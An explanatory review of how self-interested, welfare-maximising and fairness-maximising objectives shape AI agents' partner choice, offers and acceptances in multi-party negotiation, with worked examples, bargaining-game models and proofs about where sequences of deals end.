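# Self-interested, welfare-maximising and fairness-maximising objectives for AI agents in multi-party negotiation

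## The three objectives and the three decisions they govern

Multi-party negotiation involves three or more parties, some of whom may strike a deal without the rest. Software agents can now conduct these negotiations on behalf of a person or firm, and whoever builds one has to decide what it should try to achieve. A *self-interested* agent maximises its own payoff. A *welfare-maximising* agent maximises the total payoff of all the parties. A *fairness-maximising* agent maximises the payoff of whichever party ends up worst off, a rule economists call *maximin*.

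An agent's objective affects whom it approaches, what it offers and what it accepts. Nobody appears to have compared all three objectives in the same multi-party negotiation with everything else held constant, so a comparison has to draw on formal models, proofs, bargaining theory and experiments that each cover part of it.

Agents of this kind already trade real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic let agents running on its Claude language models buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and that no human stepped in once trading began. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports that firms are starting to let language-model agents choose their road-freight carriers.

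### Three firms sharing their deliveries

Heavy goods vehicles in Britain drive about 30% of their distance empty, so delivery firms can save money by carrying one another's loads. *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) works through a small case with three firms. Working alone, the firms earn profits of 1.58, 2 and 2.07. If all three pool their deliveries, better routes cut their combined costs from 3.35 to 2.47, leaving 0.88 to share. Firms 1 and 2 can gain 0.76 without firm 3. Firms 1 and 3 would gain only 0.24 as a pair, and firms 2 and 3 only 0.01.

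An agent that represents one of these firms makes three decisions. It chooses partners, proposes how to divide the gain among them, and accepts or refuses other agents' offers. *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adopts rules for the delivery case in which a randomly chosen agent proposes a group and a division each round. The deal takes effect only if everyone in the group accepts, and firms outside the group gain nothing. If anyone refuses, a new round begins in which the same saving is worth a little less. If time runs out, nobody gains. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a more general game on a similar sequence of choosing partners, making an offer and responding to it.

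Suppose first that partners always divide the gain equally. Firm 1 then receives 0.38 from a deal with firm 2 alone and 0.29 if firm 3 joins, so a self-interested agent for firm 1 leaves firm 3 out. Firm 2 would receive the same shares, so its agent agrees. A welfare-maximising agent includes all three firms because the total gain is then 0.88 rather than 0.76. A fairness-maximising agent also includes all three, because firm 3 gets 0.29 in the larger group and nothing otherwise.

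If the agents can set the division, the self-interested agent may change its partners as well as its offer. The three-firm deal has 0.12 more to share than the two-firm deal. Firm 1 could propose 0.40 for itself, 0.40 for firm 2 and 0.08 for firm 3, and all three would do better than if firms 1 and 2 dealt alone. A welfare-maximising agent is indifferent between this division and equal thirds, since both add up to 0.88. A fairness-maximising agent proposes equal thirds. Whether firm 3 accepts 0.08 depends on its *continuation value*, the final payoff it can expect if it refuses and the negotiation goes on. A self-interested agent rejects any offer below that value, even one that is better than no deal.

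### Payoffs and the outcome without a deal

A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. The *disagreement payoff* is what the party gets if nobody makes a deal; for firm 1, it is the 1.58 it earns alone. Researchers can count a party's payoff from zero or count only the gain over the disagreement payoff, often called the *surplus*. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) studies a chip-trading game and pays players based on their surplus.

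The starting point makes no difference to a self-interested or a welfare-maximising agent, because subtracting a fixed amount from each party's payoff leaves their order of preference as it was. It can matter a good deal to a fairness-maximising agent. Counted as gains, the best minimum in the delivery case is 0.29 for each firm. Counted as take-home profit, firm 1 starts out poorest, and the best minimum brings every firm to about 2.18. That would hand firm 1 roughly 0.60 of the shared gain, firm 2 about 0.18 and firm 3 about 0.11. (The units in which each party's payoff is expressed matter too, for the total as well as the minimum.)

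An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. The two-firm deal at 0.38 each is not Pareto-optimal once the firms can divide gains freely, because a split of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.08 makes all three firms better off. A Pareto-optimal outcome can still be unfair, since an agreement that gave firm 1 the entire 0.88 would also be Pareto-optimal.

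### The objectives as formulas

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ stand for the payoffs of *n* parties and d₁, d₂, …, dₙ for their disagreement payoffs.

| Objective | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Own payoff (party *i*) | xᵢ |
| Total | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ |
| Minimum (maximin) | min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) |
| Leximin | the payoffs in order from lowest to highest: the lowest decides, then the second lowest if the lowest are equal, and so on |
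| Nash product | (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ), where no party falls below its disagreement payoff |

Four invented agreements among three parties show how far the three objectives can diverge. Each payoff is a party's gain over having no deal, and "own payoff" is party 1's.

| Agreement | Payoffs | Own payoff | Total | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2, 2) | **10** | 14 | 2 | 40 |
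| B | (4, 14, 2) | 4 | **20** | 2 | 112 |
| C | (5, 5, 5) | 5 | 15 | **5** | 125 |
| D | (6, 8, 4) | 6 | 18 | 4 | **192** |

Each column has a different winner. Own payoff ranks the agreements A, D, C, B, and total payoff ranks them in almost the reverse order, B, D, C, A. The minimum puts C ahead of D and ties A with B, since the worst-off party gets 2 under both. Leximin breaks that tie by comparing the next-worst-off party, which gets 2 under A and 4 under B, so its order is C, D, B, A. The Nash product ranks them D, C, B, A. Doubling one party's gain offsets halving another's, and the product is zero if any party gains nothing, so it tends to rank agreements higher when the total gain is large and reasonably evenly shared. All four agreements are Pareto-optimal within this set, so Pareto-optimality alone cannot determine which to choose.

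Leximin is useful when at least one agent must get nothing. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three agents and two indivisible items. It calls the total payoff "utilitarian" welfare and the minimum "egalitarian" welfare. At least one agent always gets nothing, so the minimum is always zero and maximin can't distinguish between the allocations. The total is highest when agent 2 gets both items, for payoffs of (0, 17, 0). With the same valuations, leximin would give one item to agent 1 and the other to agent 3, for payoffs of (5, 0, 6) and a total of 11.

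### What more than two parties add

In a two-party negotiation, each party has only one possible partner, and everyone whose payoff might count is part of any deal. With a third party, each party has a choice of partner, and a deal can have *bystanders*, parties outside it whose payoffs may still depend on it.

Because a deal can leave bystanders, an objective must specify whose payoffs it covers. If a fairness-maximising agent in the delivery case divided gains equally and considered only the members of its own deal, it would exclude firm 3, as the self-interested agent does, because the worst-off member gets 0.38 in the pair but 0.29 in the trio. The total and the minimum below therefore cover all parties, including bystanders.

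In the delivery example, firm 3 gains nothing but keeps its old profit of 2.07. In other settings, a bystander can end up worse off than before. Ezaki and colleagues simulated a freight market in which fifty language-model agents each chose among twenty carriers on a shipper's behalf. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to a single carrier. It could not serve them all, so some shippers had to use their second and third choices, and its price rose. The agents were choosing partners rather than haggling, but the same mechanism applies to negotiation, because a choice that was sensible for one shipper worsened the terms for the others. Showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left cut the concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, so at least some of the harm came from poor information rather than the agents' objectives.

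*Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of people who could delegate their bargaining to an AI, argues that one participant's refusal to delegate also lowers the quality of the offers open to the other players. In Benac and colleagues' game, two players' commitments may help or harm a third player by advancing a goal that it values or one that it wants to prevent.

In some models, a deal cannot change the payoffs of agents who are not part of it. In the framework of Endriss and colleagues, for example, an agent's payoff depends only on the items it holds.

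### Objective, represented interest and yardstick

People discussing negotiating agents can easily confuse the objective an agent pursues with the interests of the person it represents, or with the standard a researcher uses to judge the result.

Anthropic's marketplace shows how an agent's instructions, its user's interests and the researchers' measurements can differ. Employees told an interviewer how they wanted their agents to behave; one did not want to seem "a haggler", and another asked for lowball offers. Their interest was in selling what they no longer needed and getting things they liked at a good price. The researchers measured prices, satisfaction and perceived fairness, among other things, and the results were inconsistent. In markets that mixed a stronger and a weaker Claude model, the stronger one got better prices. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one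 sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so the survey alone would not have revealed that the weaker model got worse prices. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

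An agent can also pursue its objective faithfully and still serve its user badly if it is wrong about the user's payoffs. In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books after a five-minute chat with each participant. The agent's ranking of the books matched the participant's own on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributed most of the market's shortfall to this missing information rather than to how the agents traded. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the proper test of an agent that negotiates contracts between firms is whether it advances the economic interests of the firm it represents, not whether it bargains like a human.

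The measure used to score a method need not match the objective its agents pursue. Benac and colleagues have every player maximise its own final payoff, then score the method by the total gain of all players over a baseline without negotiation. This is consistent, but a high score does not mean the agents are welfare-maximising. The same distinction appears in research on shared deliveries. Central planners commonly look for the routes with the highest total profit, which in effect treats competing firms as one team. Mak and colleagues consider this unrealistic because companies care mostly about their own profits, so they model each agent as self-interested.

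Which model negotiates better can also depend on the measure used. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) plots agreements between buyers and sellers by the share of the possible gain that each side receives. An agreement counts as efficient if the shares add up to nearly the whole gain, and as both efficient and fair if their product is also at least 0.20. For a fully efficient deal, that threshold allows any split more even than about 28 to 72. Claude reached efficient agreements more often than GPT-5.4 (21.2% against 14.5%), but the two models reached agreements that were both efficient and fair at nearly the same rate (8.5% and 8.1%).

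### Inequality aversion and "prosocial" instructions

Many experiments replace the total or the minimum with a similar objective. The usual substitute for fairness is *inequality aversion*. An inequality-averse agent maximises its own payoff minus a penalty for the gaps between its payoff and those of others. A simple form is xᵢ − λ × (the sum of the gaps), where xᵢ is the agent's payoff and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

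An example from Endriss and colleagues shows how inequality aversion differs from maximin. Two agents each hold one item. Agent 1 values its item at 3, and agent 2 values its item at 7. If they swap, agent 1 gets 12 and agent 2 gets 5. The minimum rises from 3 to 5 and the total from 10 to 17, so agent 2 would agree if it were maximising fairness or welfare. If it were inequality-averse, it would refuse at any λ, because its own payoff falls and the gap widens from 4 to 7. A *side payment*, money one party gives another to make a deal acceptable, could change its answer. If agent 1 paid agent 2 5 units, the payoffs would be 7 and 10, which is better for both and narrows the gap to 3.

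Instructions in words are even looser, because "cooperative" can describe quite different rules. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2005), an earlier overview by the same group, describes a "selfish but cooperative" agent that accepts any deal that does not lower its own payoff, and a "team worker" that requires the combined payoff of a chosen group to rise. A language model told to be cooperative might follow either rule, or neither consistently. In the book-trading experiment, agents told to play hardball did slightly better, while some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books that their users had ranked lower so that every agent could get one, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. That looks like maximin if the payoff is simply having a book. If the payoff is how much each reader wanted the book,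 the same concessions might raise or lower the minimum, and the instruction to cooperate does not specify which payoff the agent should count.

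## The rules for choosing a partner, making an offer and accepting it

In many negotiations, the parties build up an agreement piece by piece, and each piece changes what they can still get from the rest. Benac and colleagues model this as a game in which players sign binding two-party deals, one per turn. They wrote the rules for self-interested players, but they point out that welfare-maximising or fairness-maximising players could follow the same sequence of turns. Nobody appears to have run those two versions, but a small example worked out on paper shows that the three objectives can lead to three different deals.

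### Commitments, goals and payoffs

Each player has a list of actions it could promise to take. The state of the game is a table with a one for each action a player has promised and a zero for each action it hasn't. Deals can change zeros to ones but never ones to zeros, so a player that makes a bad deal is bound by it until the game ends.

Actions matter because they advance goals, and each goal needs particular actions from particular players. A linear goal counts in proportion to the share of its actions that players have promised. An all-or-nothing goal counts only when every action is in place. Suppose a player values a goal at 12, and two of its four actions are in place when the game ends. The player gets 6 if the goal is linear and nothing if it is all-or-nothing. Values can also be negative. A player's payoff adds these amounts up:

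payoff of player *i* = sum over all goals of (value of the goal to *i*) × (share of the goal achieved)

Players receive their payoffs only at the end of the game, so they have to judge a deal made midway by its continuation value, which depends on what everyone does next. In principle they can calculate this value, because all players can see one another's commitments and valuations.

The design draws on earlier interviews with humanitarian negotiators and on the 2025 United Nations climate conference in Belém, where agreement came from many small consultations rather than a single decision.

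### One turn of the game

Players take turns as proposer in a fixed order. Proposer *i* picks a partner *j* and offers a package of new commitments, some for itself and some for the partner, up to a limit for each. The partner accepts or refuses, and the turn passes to the next player.

One formula covers both the offer and the response. Let C be the commitments so far, Δ a package that the rules permit, and V a player's continuation value. The proposer solves:

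maximise Vᵢ(C + Δ) over all permitted Δ, subject to Vⱼ(C + Δ) ≥ Vⱼ(no deal this turn)

The proposer offers the package that is best for itself among those that leave the partner at least as well off as refusing would. The partner accepts it, even if the partner gains nothing. If no such package exists, the commitments stay as they are. The formula has no term for bystanders, who influence the deal only through what the proposer and partner expect them to do on later turns.

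To choose a partner, the proposer must compare the best package it could agree with each player and consider whom later proposers will approach. Benac and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search for this, a technique best known from programs that play board games. Each simulation plays out a series of partner choices, using the formula to set the package at each step. The search favours partners that have led to high payoffs for the player proposing at that step, and it gives a bonus to partners it has seldom tried. When it reaches an untried partner, it records every player's payoff in the resulting position and credits those payoffs to the choices that led there. After a set number of simulations, the proposer approaches the partner that the search chose most often.

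In small games, a computer can find the exact best deal on each turn by working backwards. On the last turn, continuation values are just the final payoffs, so the best deal is easy to identify. The computer can then calculate the value of reaching the last turn in any given state, use those values to find the best deal on the turn before, and repeat this back to the first turn.

### Putting the total or the minimum in place of own payoff

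The same three decisions look like this under each objective.

| Decision | Self-interested | Welfare-maximising | Fairness-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which partner to approach | The one whose deal gives the agent the highest own payoff | The one whose deal gives the highest total | The one whose deal gives the highest minimum |
| What to offer | The acceptable package with the highest Vᵢ | The acceptable package with the highest V₁ + … + Vₙ | The acceptable package with the highest min(V₁, …, Vₙ) |
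| When to accept | Own payoff is at least what refusal would bring | The total is at least what refusal would bring | The minimum is at least what refusal would bring |

The partner's objective, not the proposer's, determines which packages are acceptable. A welfare-maximising proposer facing a self-interested partner chooses the package with the highest total payoff among those that don't lower the partner's own payoff. That total includes the payoffs of bystanders.

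The minimum payoff causes two difficulties that the total does not. The first is that the result depends on whether the agent takes the minimum before or after averaging across simulations. The tree search keeps a running sum of each player's payoffs, which is enough to compute the average total but not the average minimum. If one simulation ends at (0, 10) and another at (10, 0), the average payoffs are (5, 5), with a minimum of 5, even though one player gets nothing in each ending. An agent that cares about the worst-off party in the final agreement therefore has to take the minimum of each ending before averaging.

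Maximising the minimum payoff can also leave an agent with no reason to make an offer. In the exact solver, a proposer makes an offer only if it strictly improves the proposer's objective. Suppose three parties would get (4, 5, 2) without a deal and (10, 10, 2) with one. The deal doubles the total from 11 to 22, but a fairness-maximising proposer would not offer it because the minimum stays at 2. This could happen often in a game with twenty players, where most two-party deals do nothing for the player with the lowest payoff. Leximin would solve the problem in this case, because the second-lowest payoff rises from 4 to 10.

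### Four possible deals on the last turn

In an invented example with three agents, P, A and B, P is the proposer on the last turn. P can offer A either deal D1 or D2, and can offer B either D3 or D4.

| Outcome | Partner | Payoffs (P, A, B) | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | – | (4, 5, 2) | 11 | 2 |
| D1 | A | (9, 5, 1) | 15 | 1 |
| D2 | A | (3, 3, 14) | **20** | 3 |
| D3 | B | (5, 5, 4) | 14 | **4** |
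| D4 | B | (8, 5, 3) | 16 | 3 |

If all three agents are self-interested, the result is D1. P gets 9, its best possible payoff, and A accepts because it gets 5 with or without the deal. B loses 1 and has no say. (A's indifference matters here. If A insisted on gaining something, P would turn to B and propose D4.)

If all three maximise welfare, P still approaches A but proposes D2, and A agrees. Both end up worse off than with no deal, P by 1 and A by 2, while B gains 12 although it is not part of the deal. If all three maximise the lowest payoff, P approaches B and proposes D3. Nobody loses, and the lowest payoff rises from 2 to 4.

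Agents in the same negotiation can have different objectives. The next table shows the outcome for each combination of P's objective and the objective shared by A and B.

| P's objective | Self-interested partners | Welfare-maximising partners | Fairness-maximising partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | D1 | D1 | D4 |
| Welfare-maximising | D4 | D2 | D2 |
| Fairness-maximising | D3 | D3 | D3 |

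A welfare-maximising P can't get a self-interested A to accept D2, because A would lose 2. Of the deals that a self-interested partner would accept, D4 has the highest total, so P has to change both its partner and its offer. P also has to know its partner's objective. If it mistook A for a welfare-maximiser and offered D2, A would refuse and the game would end with a total of 11, compared with the 15 that three self-interested agents would have reached.

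A self-interested P also ends up at D4 when its partners maximise the minimum. It prefers D1, but A refuses because D1 lowers what B gets from 2 to 1. B accepts D4, which raises the minimum to 3 and still gives P 8. A's fairness objective protects B, a bystander to D1, whereas a welfare-maximising A would not have done so, since D1 raises the total from 11 to 15 despite B's loss. A would rather have D2, but on the last turn it can only choose between the offer and no deal. An agent's objective has more influence when the agent proposes than when it responds.

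The fairness-maximising P gets D3 with every partner because, with these numbers, D3 leaves neither signatory worse off. A self-interested partner would reject a deal that helped the poorest party but left the partner worse off, just as it rejects D2.

B gains enough from D2 to compensate both of the others, but the game has no three-party deals or side payments. This is one reason a series of two-party deals can get stuck below the highest total.

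### Earlier turns and the continuation value

On earlier turns, changing an agent's objective also requires redefining the continuation value. Benac and colleagues define it by assuming that every player will maximise its own payoff for the rest of the game. If the players have a different objective, the payoffs forecast on that assumption are wrong, and adding them up or taking their minimum will not correct them.

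Suppose that on the turn before P's, the only available deal is E, which B can offer to A. E has payoffs (7, 8, 3) and would rule out any further deals. If everyone is self-interested, refusing E leads to D1. B would get 3 from E instead of 1, and A would get 8 instead of 5, so they sign.

If all three agents maximise welfare, an agent that used the old forecast would expect D1, with a total of 15, to follow a refusal, so it would accept E, which has a total of 18. But a welfare-maximising P would propose D2, with a total of 20, so B should offer nothing and wait. Fairness-maximising agents could make the same mistake, because E's minimum of 3 is higher than D1's minimum of 1 but lower than the minimum of 4 that they would get from D3.

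Rerunning the backward calculation with the new rules at every turn fixes this. In a mixed group, the calculation has to use each agent's actual objective, even when the agent doing it is self-interested. For example, a self-interested B whose two counterparts both maximise welfare should also hold back from E, because waiting will bring it 14 instead of 3.

### When everyone shares an objective

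If all agents maximise the same quantity and have the same information, nobody refuses an offer. The proposer makes an offer only when it raises the shared quantity above what refusal would bring, and the partner applies the same test. The constraint in the formula therefore no longer rules anything out, and the remaining problem is to plan the series of two-party packages that ends with the highest total or the highest minimum.

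Game theorists call this a *common-payoff* game. *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* explains that in such a game, the joint strategy with the highest expected payoff is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) calls this point obvious and credits it to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's 1972 work on teams. The best joint strategy is also Pareto-optimal for the shared payoff, but not necessarily for the parties' separate payoffs. A plan with the highest total is Pareto-optimal for both, but a plan with the highest minimum might pass up gains for everyone except the worst-off party.

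Even when agents share a goal, the best plan can be hard to find. The first of these papers shows that finding it is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The 2022 paper's main result applies to agents in the same role that follow the same strategy. If no small change to that shared strategy improves the common payoff, no agent can improve it by deviating alone. The strategy is then stable, but the team's payoff may still be well below the best it could achieve.

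Agents that share an objective can also fail to coordinate. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns against treating a common-payoff game as a problem for one decision-maker when the agents learn separately. The highest achievable payoff is the same in both cases, but several joint plans may achieve it, and each agent may pick its part from a different plan. The turn-taking game largely avoids this problem because only one agent proposes at a time, its partner sees the whole package before answering, and the next proposer can see what they agreed. The problem would return if players made their commitments simultaneously.

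Agents share an objective here only if they value every outcome identically. Two self-interested agents follow the same rule but apply it to different payoffs, so they often refuse each other's offers. Two inequality-averse agents have the same difficulty because each gives special weight to its own payoff. Even two welfare-maximising agents may disagree if they forecast the rest of the negotiation differently.

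### Requiring everyone's consent

An earlier model, from *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), prevents two agents from signing a deal that harms a third. Every agent announces what it plans to do, looks at the others' announcements, and then decides whether to commit. The joint plan binds only if all of them commit. Otherwise, they all act independently. Agents don't choose partners, because any deal must include all of them.

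This rule would change the result for self-interested agents in the four deals above. B would block D1, and both P and A would oppose D2. D3 and D4 would leave nobody worse off than no deal, and P would propose D4. So giving the bystander a veto leads to the same deal as giving P fairness-maximising partners. The drawback is that one party can also block deals that are good for the group, which is why D2 fails.

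Zhu and colleagues trained self-interested agents under this rule and compared them with several alternatives, including agents that could take instructions from a mediator trained to maximise their total payoff. One test was the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets −3 and the other gets 0. The agents that could commit learned to cooperate. The mediator that only had to maximise the total came second. A mediator whose recommendations also had to be in each agent's interest did not settle on cooperation or defection, possibly because it misjudged the agents' payoffs.

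This is weak evidence about objectives, because the agents under the mediator were still self-interested and the methods differed in how they learned as well as in what they maximised. The game also could not separate welfare from fairness, since mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has both the highest total payoff and the highest minimum payoff. The experiment does show that self-interested agents can reach the outcome with the highest total when that outcome is better for each of them than acting alone.

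Another of their tests is closer to the problem with D2. In a single round, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so the loser had no reason to agree. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, and each had a net gain of 1 over every two rounds. A self-interested A might likewise accept a loss as part of a larger package that made up for it elsewhere. The limit on new commitments per turn in Benac and colleagues' game makes such packages harder to put together.

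### Estimating the value of an unfinished deal

Working backwards from the end takes too long in large games, so Benac and colleagues tried three shortcuts for the continuation value.

- The *myopic* estimate ignores the future and counts what a player would get if the game stopped now.
- The *upper bound* is optimistic. It assumes that every goal a player likes will be completed anyway, so a new deal can matter only through the harm it does.
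- The *lower bound* is pessimistic. It assumes that others will complete the goals a player dislikes, provided that none of the players still needed for them would be hurt. Since that harm is coming regardless, the player tolerates it in a deal and concentrates on securing benefits.

A "poison pill" offer shows why the choice of estimate matters. One goal is worth 30 to both the proposer and the partner, and needs an action from each. A second goal is worth 10 to the proposer and −25 to the partner, and only the partner can complete it. The proposer offers both goals as a package. A myopic partner calculates 30 − 25 = 5 and accepts. It should refuse, because the proposer also wants the first goal and would agree to it later without the second, which would give the partner 30. A partner that uses the upper bound rejects the package, because it counts the 30 as already secure and the package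 then only loses it 25. Using the lower bound does not help, because the package's value is still higher than that of the current position.

The proposer's objective determines whether it makes such an offer. A self-interested proposer would, because it gets 40 from the package and only 30 from the first goal alone. A welfare-maximising or fairness-maximising proposer would leave out the second goal, which lowers the total from 60 to 45 and the minimum from 30 to 5. A myopic partner with either of those objectives would still accept the package, since both the total and the minimum rise from zero, but a proposer that shared its objective would have no reason to exploit its myopia.

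These shortcuts can't be adapted simply by adding up the players' upper bounds, because that does not give a sensible upper bound for the total. Before anyone acts on the poison-pill goal, the proposer's upper bound includes +10 for achieving it, while the partner's includes 0 for not achieving it. The total of 10 is impossible because the goal can't be both achieved and not achieved. A welfare-maximising agent should first add up what each goal is worth to everyone, which is −15 for the poison-pill goal, and then assume that goals with a positive sum will go ahead. There is no equally simple method for the minimum, because which party is worst off depends on all the goals together.

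### What Benac and colleagues tested

All their experiments used self-interested play. The synthetic games had ten players and fifteen goals, and each turn allowed up to two new commitments per player. The researchers varied how far the players' interests conflicted, how many goals were all-or-nothing, and whether goals were mostly beneficial, mostly harmful or balanced. They generated fifty random games for every combination of settings.

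In the small games, where each player had only one or two possible commitments, the shortcuts could be compared with exact self-interested play. Their estimates were least accurate when beneficial and harmful goals were balanced, and generally got worse as conflict increased and more goals became all-or-nothing.

The large games gave each player five possible commitments, too many to solve the games exactly. Benac and colleagues instead compared the total payoff with the no-negotiation baseline, in which each player makes whatever commitments suit it best. These are the average differences in the games with more conflict.

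| Estimate | Balanced goals | Mostly beneficial | Mostly harmful | Mostly harmful, with poison pills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | **+14.5** | +46.9 | +5.7 | −12.8 |
| Upper bound | −14.5 | −260.5 | **+12.4** | **+11.6** |
| Lower bound | −34.1 | **+53.7** | −185.8 | −196.6 |

No estimate worked well in every kind of game. Adding poison pills turned the myopic players' small gain into a loss but hardly affected players using the upper bound. Those players did very badly when most goals were beneficial, probably because players who expect good outcomes anyway see little reason to sign deals. Their loss grew from about 5 when all the goals were linear to 567 when half were all-or-nothing. In the games with less conflict, the myopic estimate did best except when there were poison pills.

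The researchers also built five larger games from the Harvard Negotiation Challenge, a climate negotiation exercise in which participants play countries. Each game had 22 players, 45 goals and about 200 rounds. Compared with no negotiation, the total payoff rose by 26.6 with the lower bound and by 18.9 with the myopic estimate, but fell by 82.7 with the upper bound. The difference between the two gains is small compared with the variation across games, so it is uncertain which is larger.

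The five games are also versions of a single exercise rather than five separate negotiations. A language model helped to convert the same set of position papers into a game five times. On average, any two versions shared only about a third of their listed actions word for word, or 55% when the researchers matched actions by meaning.

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, did far worse than any of the three estimates when it chose the partners and offers in the climate games. The total fell 2,237 below the baseline, or roughly 100 per player. The model was instructed to maximise the proposer's payoff with an offer the partner would rationally accept, and it had no training for the game. Models have since improved so much that this result is a poor guide to what current ones would do.

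In the climate games, changing only the estimation method moved the total by more than 100 points, with every player's objective unchanged. An experiment comparing objectives would need to give all its agents equally good forecasts, or differences in forecasting could easily hide the effect of the objectives. It would also need to report more than the total. Benac and colleagues suggest alternatives including the smallest improvement for any player and the share of players who gain.

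### The versions that nobody has run

A longer version of the paper adds two agents that learn from experience, but it does not test the other objectives either. One of them learns to predict the acting player's final payoff, so its objective is also self-interested.

The paper describes a central planner that looks for the best outcome for the whole group. The planner ignores turns and consent, assigns every commitment itself, and maximises either the total payoff or the Nash product. In the four-deal example, it would choose D2 under either objective. D2 has the highest total, and because the paper's Nash product multiplies the payoffs themselves, D2 scores 3 × 3 × 14 = 126, against 120 for D4 and 100 for D3. But P and A would both do better with no deal than with D2, and a product of gains over no deal would have excluded it. Agents therefore wouldn't necessarily agree to a planner's solution,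 even when it includes some concern for fairness.

The paper gives no planner that maximises the minimum payoff, although one would be simple to add. It would maximise a number *z* while keeping every player's payoff at or above *z*. The resulting *z* would be an upper limit on the payoff that fairness-maximising agents could secure for the worst-off player through two-party deals. Measuring how close they come to that limit would still require running the negotiation.

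## Proofs about where a sequence of deals ends

A planner can choose the best outcome directly, but negotiating agents can reach it only through deals that the parties will accept. Endriss and colleagues prove that, in a simple kind of negotiation where agents trade indivisible items, the rule agents use to accept deals determines what kind of outcome they reach, whichever partners they choose along the way. They build on 1998 work by the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, whose agents traded tasks.

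### The trading model

A fixed group of agents holds a fixed set of items, and each item has one holder. Every agent has a payoff for each bundle of items it could hold, and a bundle can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. A deal can move any number of items among any number of agents at once. Agents keep making deals until no acceptable deal remains.

This setting differs in three ways from the game of binding commitments. Agents can undo a deal by moving the items back, so no deal rules out a later outcome. An agent's payoff depends only on the items it holds, so a deal never affects the payoffs of agents who aren't part of it. Agents are myopic, meaning they judge a deal only by comparing their payoffs just before and just after it. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) describes this as reasonable for agents that are very averse to risk or can't reason about the future.

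The model does not specify how agents find partners or which of several acceptable deals they propose, so its results concern only their decisions about which deals to accept.

| Acceptance rule | When the parties sign | Where dealing must end |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, with side payments | Every party gains, after payments | The maximum total |
| Self-interested, without side payments | No party loses and at least one gains | A Pareto-optimal allocation |
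| Equitable | The lowest payoff among the parties rises | The maximum minimum |

The three proofs have the same structure. Every acceptable deal raises some measure of the outcome, so the agents can never return to an earlier allocation. The number of allocations is finite, so the deals must stop. If they stopped before reaching the outcome in the last column, an acceptable deal would still be available, which is a contradiction.

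### Self-interested agents that can pay one another

With side payments, a deal can benefit everyone involved exactly when it raises the total payoff.

Suppose first that every party gains more than it pays. Then the parties' combined gain is greater than their combined payments, which add up to zero because whatever one party pays, another receives. The combined gain is therefore positive, and since bystanders' payoffs stay the same, the total payoff rises.

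Suppose that a deal with *k* parties raises the total by *S*. Each winner can pay its whole gain into a pot, and each loser can take full compensation from it. Splitting the remaining *S* equally makes every party better off by *S*/*k*. A party whose payoff changes by gᵢ therefore pays gᵢ − S/k, where a negative number means that it receives money. The payments add up to S − S = 0.

In one of the paper's examples, agent 1 holds two items. It values the pair at 7, and agent 2 values the pair at 8. Selling the pair to agent 2 raises the total value by 1, and at a price of 7.5 each agent gains 0.5.

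Every deal that self-interested agents sign raises the total, so they must eventually stop. They can stop only at an allocation with the maximum total, because from any other allocation a single deal could raise the total, and some set of payments would make that deal attractive to everyone involved.

A single deal among all the agents could reach the maximum total in one step. The stronger result is that they can still reach it however poorly they choose their early deals. If they run out of time first, the total is still higher than when they started.

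In this setting, self-interested agents with money sign the same deals as agents that accept any deal that raises total welfare. The two objectives still differ in how agents set prices, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any agent a minimum share of the gain. The theorem also assumes that agents can afford the payments. An agent may need almost as much money as it gains from the whole negotiation, and Endriss and colleagues question whether that is realistic when the items are scarce.

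### Self-interested agents without money

Suppose agent 1 holds an item worth 4 to it and 7 to agent 2. Handing it over would raise total welfare by 3. If payments are allowed, agent 2 could pay 5.5, and each agent would gain 1.5. Without payments, agent 1 would lose 4, so it keeps the item and total welfare stays at 4.

A welfare-maximising agent 1 would give the item away. A fairness-maximising agent 1 would be indifferent, because one of the two agents gets nothing either way. The gift is better under leximin, because payoffs of (0, 7) have the same minimum as (4, 0) but a higher second-lowest payoff.

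Self-interested agents can still guarantee a Pareto-optimal allocation if each is willing to sign a deal that leaves its own payoff unchanged. Every deal they sign makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, so the total payoff rises and the deals must stop. If the final allocation were not Pareto-optimal, another allocation would make some agent better off and none worse off, and the agents would accept a deal leading to it.

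Agents must be willing to accept deals that bring them no gain. Without money, an agent holding something useless to it has no selfish reason to give it to someone who needs it, because the recipient can't offer even a token payment.

Guaranteeing Pareto optimality is much weaker than guaranteeing the maximum total welfare. Both allocations of the single item are Pareto-optimal, so the result depends entirely on who held it at the start.

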